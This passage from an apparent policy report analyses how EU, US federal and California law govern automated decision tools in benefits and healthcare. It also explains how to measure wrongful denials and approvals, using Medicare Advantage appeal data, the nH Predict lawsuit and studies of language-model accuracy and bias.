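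The office using the tool must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the tool in use, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them. Public bodies and some other deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the tool. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

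The Act requires thresholds in advance, which is a strength, but it sets no minimum accuracy for benefits tools. Its accuracy duty concerns the tool's own performance. A careful provider might also compare decisions made with and without the tool as part of its risk management, but the Act doesn't expressly require this.

Technical standards are meant to supply more detail. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, says that only one of the standards for high-risk tools had appeared by then and the rest were still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that this standard covers the provider's quality management system. A company could follow it and still have no official benchmark for accuracy.

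The duties for tools on the Annex III list were due to begin in August 2026, but a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new date is fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Tools already in use on that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. A tool that goes live in a benefits office in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years before its provider and the office have to comply.

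### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and all three require safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

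"Solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" on every result. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case.

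Actual reliance therefore matters, but the judgment doesn't specify how much is enough. A bank that refuses 99 per cent of low-scoring applicants clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70 per cent would be harder to classify. Even a 99 per cent rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, because a caseworker might investigate each case and find that the tool is nearly always right. The judgment also concerned two separate organisations. A court might apply it to a tool and a caseworker in the same benefits office, but that office can't blame another organisation for the output, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller.

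The EU is considering changes to its data protection rules. Arthur Cox reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed its position. Article 22 still applies during the negotiations.

### "Principal basis" in the US government

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on access to government services and benefits. An AI use can be high-impact even when a human oversees it.

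Because the wording is "a principal basis" and not "the principal basis", an output can be one of several, and an agency can't escape the rule just by showing that its staff also consider something else. The test is still looser than the EU's. The memorandum doesn't include a long set of worked examples, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether a one-page summary is a principal basis for a decision on an eighty-page file.

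The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding requests for important federal benefits. An agency can conclude that a particular tool with a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, but it must document its reasons.

For high-impact uses, agencies have to follow seven minimum practices. They must:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects its expected real-world use;
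- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer people affected by a decision a way to appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

An agency without access to a supplier's model or data can still test the model by submitting cases and examining the outputs. This is useful for a benefits office because it already has the cases it needs.

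Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. After that, they are supposed to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless a waiver or an exception for pilots applies. They must document their compliance, be ready to report it to the Office of Management and Budget, and publish summaries of their waivers, but they don't have to publish full test results. An outsider therefore can't conclude from the passed deadline that agencies have tested their tools well, and would need the test records to find out.

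### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making under the state's Consumer Privacy Act. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to businesses, so they would not cover a state benefits office. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to that technology.

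A tool is covered if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Under the rules, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

A business covered by the rules must carry out a risk assessment, notify people before using the tool, explain its role on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. For some hiring decisions, it can also refuse if the tool works for its intended purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. That gives employers a reason to test the tool, because they will need evidence if someone challenges them.

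### One summary under four laws

In the case of the woman whose overtime ended in March, the tool gives her income for the past year, leaves out her employer's letter and adds a final line: "Suggested outcome: refuse." In this hypothetical, a European benefits office uses the tool under the two EU laws, and an American federal agency uses it under M-25-21. The hypothetical for California is a private landlord who uses a similar tool to summarise rental applications.

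The person reviewing the case might read the whole file and form an independent view, or read only the summary and accept its suggestion.

| Law | Reviewer reads the file | Reviewer relies on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not covered | Probably covered after SCHUFA |
| M-25-21 | Presumed high-impact, but the agency could argue otherwise | High-impact |
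| California rules | Not covered if the reviewer also has the necessary skill and authority | Covered |

The result under the AI Act is the same in both columns because the Act treats a specific recommendation on eligibility as high-risk, whoever reviews it. An official can apply this rule more easily before launch, since nobody has to predict how carefully caseworkers will read. Under California's rules, the result differs for the same software because it depends on what the reviewer does. This reflects the tool's actual influence more closely, but the landlord could promise careful review and then fail to provide it.

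Article 22 has the most drastic consequence because the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle. An office that falls within it needs one of the exceptions before it can use the tool that way. For a public body, the exception will usually be a law authorising automated decisions with suitable safeguards. If the file contains medical letters, further limits on using health data apply. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the office can go ahead once it and the provider have met their duties.

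If the provider deletes only the last line, the summary still gives the woman's past income and omits the letter. Under the Commission's draft, the tool probably changes from high-risk to exempt, as long as the caseworker has to review the relevant evidence. The provider would then no longer have to meet the accuracy, logging and oversight duties, even though a caseworker who reads only the summary will probably still refuse her.

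That line matters less under the other three laws. If a summary is the only thing an American official reads, it could be a principal basis for the decision. A Californian landlord who reads only the summary would struggle to show that anyone had analysed the other relevant information. How Article 22 would apply is less certain, because SCHUFA concerned a score with an obvious bearing on the outcome, and a court might treat a page of facts differently.

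### The dispute over neutral summaries

Supporters of the exemption argue first that it is proportionate. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* says that the Commission has resisted pressure to widen the high-risk category and wants classification to be "proportionate, targeted and safety-based". If every summariser, translator and transcription program in a benefits office were high-risk, providers would have to document and assess many tools that rarely affect an outcome. Some offices might give up useful tools or, worse, let staff paste files into a general chat assistant.

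Supporters can also cite the duty to read the source, since the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that people who read the source can correct a misleading summary.

Critics reply that a summary may not be neutral even if it makes no recommendation. They can cite Rickman's paired care records and the barristers' objection to the Home Office's tools, both of which concern what summaries leave out.

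The European Commission's examples strengthen the critics' case. A tool that organises an asylum file is exempt only if it doesn't rank materials by importance or omit any items. A tool that sorts visa documents can't hide them or label some "less useful". But a program that reduces eighty pages to one has to select what is important and leave out most of the rest. The draft removes the exemption from an interview summariser that adds to what the applicant said, but doesn't expressly do the same for one that leaves part of it out, although omission is the error that matters for the woman with the overtime letter.

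A supporter of the exemption could argue that a summary that omits a decisive fact isn't "neutral", so it never qualified. That reading is sensible, but it means a provider has to test for neutrality. The provider could give the tool files with known decisive facts, count how many of those facts reach the summary, and repeat the test with personal details changed. The Commission already says that a provider must be able to "demonstrate" that an exemption applies. Its final guidelines could explain that, for a summariser, describing the tool isn't enough.

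The exemption is easier to defend for a two-page letter that the caseworker will read anyway than for a 50-page interview transcript, where some of the time saved may come from the caseworker reading less of it. A provider that advertises this saving could weaken its claim to the exemption, because its sales material counts as evidence of the tool's intended purpose.

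## Measuring wrong approvals, denials and recommendations

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk tool to state the tool's accuracy. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to harm, because two equally accurate tools can make different proportions of wrongful denials and approvals. Suppose the benefits office tries two tools on the same 10,000 cases, 6,000 from eligible people and 4,000 from ineligible people, and caseworkers accept every recommendation. Each tool gets 500 cases wrong, but the strict tool makes 400 wrongful denials and 100 wrongful approvals, while the lenient tool makes 100 wrongful denials and 400 wrongful approvals.

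| | Strict tool | Lenient tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Eligible people refused | 400 of 6,000 (6.7%) | 100 of 6,000 (1.7%) |
| Ineligible people accepted | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 400 of 4,300 (9.3%) | 100 of 3,700 (2.7%) |
| Total cost | 1,700 units | 800 units |

The last row counts a wrongful approval as one unit of harm and a wrongful denial as four. The strict tool's total is 400 × 4 + 100 × 1 = 1,700 units, and the lenient tool's is 100 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 800. The lenient tool does less harm whenever a wrongful denial is even slightly more harmful than a wrongful approval, so the office can choose between the tools without defending the number four.

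The share of denials that are wrong depends on who applies as well as the tool. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants were ineligible and the strict tool kept the same error rates, it would refuse 600 eligible people and 975 ineligible ones. About 38 per cent of its refusals would then be wrong, compared with 9 per cent before. A supplier's figure from another office may therefore be a poor estimate for this one.

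A program that does nothing can even score higher on accuracy than an AI tool. In the student-support data that Atkinson used, a program that recommended no action for every student would have matched his reference rule 91.8 per cent of the time two weeks into the course, but it would have missed every student who needed help. Three tools built on the language model GPT-4o matched the rule between 47.5 and 79.9 per cent of the time.

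### How sure to be before denying

Many tools give a probability instead of a verdict, and the office has to decide how sure it must be before it denies. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is ineligible. If the office denies, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_denial, where C_denial is the cost of a wrongful denial. If it approves, the expected cost is *p* × C_approval. Denying is cheaper when

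(1 − *p*) × C_denial < *p* × C_approval,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_denial ÷ (C_denial + C_approval).

If a wrong denial has a cost of four units and a wrong approval a cost of one, the threshold for denial is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. When an applicant is 70 per cent likely to be ineligible, the expected cost is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units for denying and 0.7 for approving, so the office should approve, even though the applicant is probably ineligible. At 90 per cent, the expected cost is 0.4 for denying and 0.9 for approving, so the office should deny.

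Offices can usually investigate before deciding. Suppose a full investigation costs 0.4 units and always finds the right answer. The office should then investigate only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.9, approving everyone below that range and denying everyone above it. In practice, the costs may matter most for deciding which cases to investigate.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If a tool gives a group of applicants a 0.8 probability of being ineligible, about 80 per cent of them should turn out to be ineligible, and the office has to check this on its own cases. When a language model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", it may not be right 90 per cent of the time.

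The law can also override the rule. If applicants must show that they are more likely than not to qualify, the legislature has in effect set the threshold at 0.5, and the office can't approve someone it believes is 70 per cent likely to be ineligible. The office can still investigate doubtful cases more thoroughly when a wrongful denial would do serious harm.

### Who should set the costs

How much worse it is to refuse an eligible person than to pay an ineligible one is a policy question, so neither the supplier nor the engineer who chooses the threshold should decide it. For a public benefit, the legislature, or a minister or senior official who answers to it, should decide after hearing from claimants, caseworkers and auditors. They should set the relative weight of the two errors and publish it before testing.

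If an office denies an application whenever *p*, the probability that approval would be wrong, exceeds a threshold *t*, it implicitly treats a wrongful denial as *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as a wrongful approval, even if it has never discussed how to weigh the two errors. A threshold of 0.5 makes them equally bad, and a threshold of 0.6 makes a wrongful denial one and a half times as bad. An auditor who knows the threshold can calculate this ratio and ask whether anyone intended it.

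One ratio won't suit every kind of case, because wrongly approving a fuel payment costs money, while wrongly approving unnecessary surgery can injure the patient. Private organisations may also gain from their own errors, as when a wrongful denial saves an insurer money but harms the patient. A regulator then has to set the ratio, or penalise wrongful denials so that the insurer's losses are closer to the patient's.

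### Errors that nobody sees

To count wrongful denials, the benefits office needs to know which of the people it refused were eligible. It usually doesn't know this because of **selective labels**, which means that the true outcome is visible only for some cases, typically those that were approved. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Similarly, the benefits office may discover a wrongful approval when it later checks someone's earnings, but it usually closes the file after a refusal.

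Old decisions are an unreliable substitute for the missing answers. If the office treats last year's decisions as correct, a tool that copies them all, including the caseworkers' wrongful denials, will get a perfect score, and a tool that would have approved the people wrongly denied will score lower.

Appeals don't reveal the error rate among denials either. Suppose the office denies 1,000 applications, 100 people appeal and 80 succeed. Assume that the appeal decisions are all correct. The error rate could then be anywhere from 8 per cent (80 ÷ 1,000), if none of the other 900 denials was wrong, to 98 per cent (980 ÷ 1,000), if all of them were. Applying the 80 per cent success rate to everyone assumes that people who don't appeal were wrongly denied as often as those who do.

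A random sample narrows the range. Suppose the office picks 200 of the 900 unappealed denials at random, and experienced reviewers find that 30, or 15 per cent, were wrong. The best estimate for all 1,000 denials is 80 + 0.15 × 900 = 215 errors, or 21.5 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 17 and 26 per cent. This range spans 9 percentage points, compared with 90 from the appeals alone. The office also needs a random sample of approvals.

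### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance is a good place to apply this because insurers publish appeal figures that critics often treat as error rates. Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7 per cent), according to KFF. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 49.8 million in 2023.

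In June 2026, the US health department's inspector general published a review of admissions to skilled nursing facilities after a hospital stay, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of requests overall, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Patients appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and insurers overturned 95 per cent of the appealed denials. Healthcare Dive reports much lower success rates for appeals over two other kinds of care, although patients appealed about a third of those denials.

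The method used for the benefits office gives these ranges:

| Type of request | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9–98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | About a third | 43% | 14–81% |
| Long-term care hospital | About a third | 36% | 12–79% |

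Even the lower ends are approximate, because a successful appeal doesn't always mean the denial was wrong. Medicare Advantage plans could have wrongly denied anywhere from about 380,000 to 4 million requests in 2024.

The inspector general inferred from the high overturn rate that "some enrollees were initially denied medically necessary care", in a passage quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. That conclusion is well supported, but a claim that 95 per cent of the denials were wrong would not be.

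UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 per cent of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. Its first decisions may have been very bad, or it may give way to almost anyone who appeals. Neither explanation is reassuring for patients who didn't appeal, but only a review of their records would show how many of them should have had the care.

Insurers prefer to cite approvals. According to California Insider, a spokesman for CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, said that the company approves more than 95 per cent of "all eligible" requests within 24 hours. The same article lists CVS among the insurers that denied more than 10 per cent of requests. Both can be true, because the company's figure covers only requests that it considers eligible and so leaves out patients whom it wrongly considers ineligible.

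### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over an insurer's algorithm concerns nH Predict, built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Families sued in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lead case. Gene Lokken, 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died.

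The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but also that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals showed that about 0.2 per cent of the denials were wrong, and it is unknown how many of the other 99.8 per cent were. The 90 per cent figure therefore can't establish that the tool caused many wrongful denials, though the plaintiffs may be right that it did.

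The newsletter also reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. This would be stronger evidence than the appeals, because staff who must match a prediction have little power to overrule it.

UnitedHealth has said that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and that the tool helps staff, families and care providers plan what a patient will need. In February 2025, a federal judge let two contract claims proceed and dismissed the others. The judge did not find that the tool was inaccurate or that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

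The inspector general's figures and the lawsuit concern different decisions, though people often cite them together. NaviHealth handled about half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14 per cent of them, according to DistilINFO, and insurers overturned 97 per cent of the denials that patients appealed. Those requests were for admission, while the complaint is about nH Predict, a tool that predicts when care should end. The figures are a reason to examine naviHealth's decisions closely, but they don't show how nH Predict affected those decisions.

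### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, run by the federal government, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when it began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, Medicare says only a licensed clinician may recommend non-payment.

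The companies earn a percentage of the savings from the claims they deny. Medicare says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how many people appeal. Suppose a company earns $10 for a denial, but loses the fee and pays a penalty if the patient wins an appeal. If patients appeal 11.5 per cent of wrongful denials, as they did denials in general in Medicare Advantage, and always win, the company keeps its fee 88.5 per cent of the time. The penalty would have to be at least

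$10 × 0.885 ÷ 0.115 ≈ $77

to stop a wrongful denial from paying. That is nearly eight times the fee. Random audits would let Medicare use a smaller penalty, since it would no longer depend on patients to find the errors.

The trial has reduced the use of the targeted treatments. In a research letter described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, after allowing for changes elsewhere, spinal steroid injections fell 15.0 per cent from their earlier level and use of the other targeted services fell 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that don't yet need authorisation. This makes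 it more likely that the new requirement caused the fall.

The fall could be in wasteful treatment that Medicare was right to stop, in necessary treatment that patients lost, or in both. Neprash says this is the key question and nobody can answer it yet. It is a selective-labels problem, made harder because some doctors may have stopped sending requests. Their patients would have no denial to appeal, and an audit of denials would miss them. Researchers would have to compare patients' health, such as their pain and later operations, in the six states with that of patients elsewhere.

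The comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of prior authorisation itself, because these treatments didn't need prior authorisation before 2026. To learn what the AI adds, Medicare would have to run the same reviews without AI in some places.

Patients and doctors describe long delays. An Oklahoma farmer spent ten hours on the road for one injection because of a new approval step, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Abe Sutton, whose federal office runs the trial, told reporters that it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". But released records show that within the first three months, Medicare asked at least four of the six companies to explain problems or submit plans to correct them. These records support the complaints about delay, but individual stories can't show how common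 wrongful denials are.

### Tools that may approve but not refuse

Some states have responded to such disputes by treating approvals and refusals differently. Texas Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars companies that review requests for insurers from using an automated system to make any part of a refusal. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a licensed clinician to make that judgement. These laws cover only part of the market because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

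The error-cost rule partly supports this approach. If a wrongful denial is much worse than a wrongful approval, it makes sense to automate quick approvals and have clinicians review possible denials. The automated approvals still need testing, especially where an unnecessary treatment could hurt someone.

An approve-only tool can also cause wrongful denials. Cohere Health, the WISeR company in Texas, says that its technology is "never used to deny care", only to automate approvals. Officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. If the tool approves the easy requests and sends the rest to a clinician, the clinician soon learns that the tool did not approve any of them, and may look harder for a reason to refuse. An evaluator could test this by mixing in unmarked requests that the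 tool would have approved and counting how many the clinicians refuse. Patients whose requests were used in the test would need a quick second review.

### Language models as recommenders

Selective labels make live decisions hard to score, so researchers often test language models on invented cases whose correct answers they know. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested eight models on rules with nested exceptions. In one invented insurance policy, damage caused by reaching a defective part isn't covered, unless the project is worth at least £100 million. That exception doesn't apply if the fault is in the design, unless the project is worth at least £500 million.

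The researchers wrote 225 scenarios in four areas. The leading models they tested on two British citizenship requirements got every answer right. In March 2026, they tested models on an invented law for certifying spacecraft crew. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61. Every error in the March tests was a wrongful denial. The researchers then ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed, and it was wrong all 70 times. An office that took repeated identical answers as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

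In April, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right under the same model name and instructions, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The researchers knew of no announced version change. Their results are therefore weak evidence about any model on sale now, but they are a good reason for an office to repeat its tests after launch.

They also tried to fix Claude Opus 4.6's errors in March by telling it to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful denials fell from 7 to 4, but wrongful approvals rose from 0 to 20, and accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 per cent. With a wrongful denial weighted four times as heavily as a wrongful approval, the new instructions are worse, because the total rises from 7 × 4 = 28 to 4 × 4 + 20 = 36. Despite the lower accuracy, they would be better if a wrongful denial counted more than about 6.7 times as much, because avoiding three wrongful denials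 would then outweigh adding 20 wrongful approvals.

All three researchers are listed under Aethis, a company that sells a rival product in which a fixed program applies the rules. The product's perfect score on the 225 scenarios shows only that it followed the rules its makers had encoded. The researchers also wrote some of the hardest scenarios after seeing where models failed. But they published their cases and withdrew an earlier finding that they couldn't reproduce. The shift from denials to approvals is the most useful result here. Atkinson found something similar when he instructed a model to stop recommending too much help for students and it then recommended too little.

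Atkinson's results give an office reason to be wary of saving money by having a second language model grade the recommendations. His automated judge scored the less accurate of two tools higher. It also gave different scores, 0.849 and 0.918, to two other tools that recommended exactly the same actions. Those two used the same program for their decisions and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation, so the judge couldn't have been scoring the decisions alone. The tool it scored highest was, however, among the most accurate.

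### Changing a name, sex or race

Rickman tested care summaries by changing only a person's gender, and recommendations have been tested in a similar way. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 205 emergency patients. Each record had up to 12 versions, combining two sexes with six racial groups, for a total of 2,280 cases. Seven models then rated the urgency of each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

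GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for identical symptoms, a gap of two-thirds of a level. Asking the model to reason before answering reduced the gap to about 0.2. Four other models also showed statistically significant differences by sex, race or the two combined. Lee and colleagues write that all the models were biased, but they found no significant difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini.

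A model can pass a test for demographic bias and still be bad at the job. In a separate test on hospital records, o3-mini rated 43 per cent of patients as less urgent than the nurses had. Some of those nurses may have been wrong, and the models were old by 2026, but an office that tested only for demographic bias would not check whether the ratings were accurate. An unfair rating can also affect the other patients in a queue, because resources are scarce.

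The wording of a test can also hide bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose candidates for job interviews. With simple prompts, telling the models not to discriminate appeared to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates.

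Both studies found gaps that favoured groups who more often face discrimination. An evaluator who looked only for harm to those groups would have missed these gaps. The hiring result also suggests that an office should test with its own instructions, forms and targets, because a system that shows no gap with a simplified prompt may show one when these are added.

### Comparing tools with people

People make wrong decisions too, as the Home Office's own checks on asylum casework found. It would be foolish to reject a tool for making 300 errors if caseworkers make 400. The objection that critics hold AI to an impossible standard is therefore reasonable, but comparing the tool fairly with caseworkers is harder than it seems.

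Wrong decisions are hard to measure when people disagree about the right answer. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) used fictional case descriptions to test 18 physicians and 17 psychologists in Poland, along with seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Participants rated how well each person described functioned and said whether that person needed constant or long-term care, which affects entitlement to support.

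The two professions rated functioning similarly, but psychologists said yes in an average of 5.4 of their ten cases and physicians in 3.7. Most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, washing and dressing, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models decided more like the physicians. Ratings of functioning were not significantly linked to decisions about support for either the people or the models.

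The study was small, so it may have missed a weak association, and it had no agreed correct answers. It still shows that a model's measured accuracy can depend on whose decisions are used as the standard. An office that used physicians' decisions would find the models fairly accurate, while one that used psychologists' decisions would find them too strict. The disagreement is partly about what the law means, and someone with the authority to decide that should do so before anyone counts errors.

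For a fair comparison, the tool and the caseworkers need the same cases, including the difficult ones, and the same evidence. Reviewers should establish the correct answers without knowing whether the tool or a caseworker made each decision. The caseworkers should have their normal workload, since people taking part in a study may be unusually careful or rushed. If caseworkers will use the tool's advice, the office must also test the decisions they make with it.

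To find out whether the tool or the caseworkers make fewer errors on yes-or-no decisions, reviewers need to examine only the cases where the two disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 2,000 cases, and reviewers side with the tool in 60 and the caseworkers in 40. The tool has made 20 fewer errors, although a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in eighteen if the two were equally accurate. The same 100 reviews show the difference in wrongful denials and in wrongful approvals. To estimate how many errors each makes in total, the office also needs to review a random sample of the other 1,900 cases, where both may have made the same mistake.

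Applicants can be worse off with the tool even if it makes no more errors than caseworkers do. If each caseworker has a 4 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an eligible woman, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that two in a row refuse her is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 per cent. If a tool wrongly refuses her and always gives the same answer to the same file, it will refuse her again when she reapplies. Caseworkers' mistakes aren't fully independent, as the faulty guidance on Carer's Allowance showed, so the advantage of a second caseworker is smaller than this calculation implies. The office can measure that advantage by giving a sample of refused files to a different caseworker and, separately, running them through the tool again.

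## Measuring errors when resources are scarce

When the benefits office wrongly approves a claim, it loses money, but no other applicant loses a benefit. If home care places are limited, wrongly giving one person a place denies it to someone else. Suppose a council has 500 places and 2,000 applicants. It uses a tool to rank the applicants by need and gives places to the top 500. Experienced assessors then visit all the applicants and find that the tool's top 500 includes only 350 of the 500 people most in need.

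| | Among the 500 most in need | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a place | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Refused | 150 | 1,350 | 1,500 |

The tool classified 350 + 1,350 = 1,700 applicants correctly, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. But it missed 30 per cent of the people the care was meant for. Accuracy looks high because most applicants could not get a place. Even choosing applicants at random would be 62.5 per cent accurate on average.

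There are 150 errors of each kind because every person wrongly given a place displaces someone who should have had it. The benefits office can change its threshold to trade wrongful denials against wrongful approvals, depending on how harmful each is. The council can't make that trade because it has exactly 500 places, so it has to improve the ranking or find more places.

The number of people displaced doesn't show how much harm the mistakes do. Suppose the 150 displaced people need an average of 21 hours of help a week, and the people who took their places need 19. The council has then misdirected 150 × 2 = 300 hours of care a week. If the averages are 35 and 15 hours, it has misdirected 3,000. In the first case, the tool has misranked people close to the cut-off, whom two assessors might also have ranked in different orders. In the second, it has missed people in serious need. An evaluator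 should report the difference in need as well as the number of people displaced.

Mistakes in the ranking matter only if they move someone across the cut-off. If the tool swaps the people who should be 1st and 400th, both still get care, but if it swaps the 500th and 501st, one of them loses it. A score for the quality of the whole ranking counts both kinds of mistake. If the council can't reassess everyone, it should concentrate on people ranked between about 400 and 600. It also needs a random sample from further down, or it will miss anyone in serious need whom the tool ranked, say, 1,800th.

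Appeals are less useful here than for approvals. The woman ranked 501st may find no mistake in her own file, because she lost her place when the tool overstated someone else's need. If she appeals and wins, the council has to fund an extra place or take one from another person.

### What the tool ranks people by

So far, the council has been trying to rank people by need. But databases don't usually record need, so developers choose something they do record, such as spending or days in hospital, for the tool to predict. This quantity is called the tool's target. A tool can predict its target very well and still direct help to the wrong people.

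The best-known example is an American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes the algorithm as using predicted healthcare costs in place of health needs. Its cost predictions seemed about equally reliable for Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, so equal spending did not mean equal need.

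Suppose each unit of need leads to £1,000 of spending in one group, but only £700 in another whose members find it harder to see a doctor. A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least £7,000. People in the first group qualify with 7 units of need, while those in the second must have 10, so they have to be 43 per cent sicker to get the same help. With more data or a better model, the programme could predict costs more precisely, but this gap would remain.

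Testing the tool against spending records wouldn't reveal whether it underestimates some people's needs. The evaluator needs a measure of need that doesn't depend on spending, such as an assessor's visit, and should use it to compare people from different groups to whom the tool gives the same score. In home care, a man whose daughter looks after him may have used very few paid hours, so a tool that predicts paid hours will rank him low. A tool that relies on summaries could also rank women too low if the summaries understate their needs, as some in Rickman's study did.

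Need may be the wrong target. Someone who will move into a nursing home next month may have the greatest need of all 2,000 applicants but gain the least from home care. The council could give places to the people who are worst off or to the people whom the care would help most. These groups differ, so the council has to choose between them before anyone can count who has been displaced.

### Past decisions in the data

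Zhang and Coston studied another way to get the target wrong, which they call decision dependency. It arises when an organisation's past decisions have changed the outcomes in its records.

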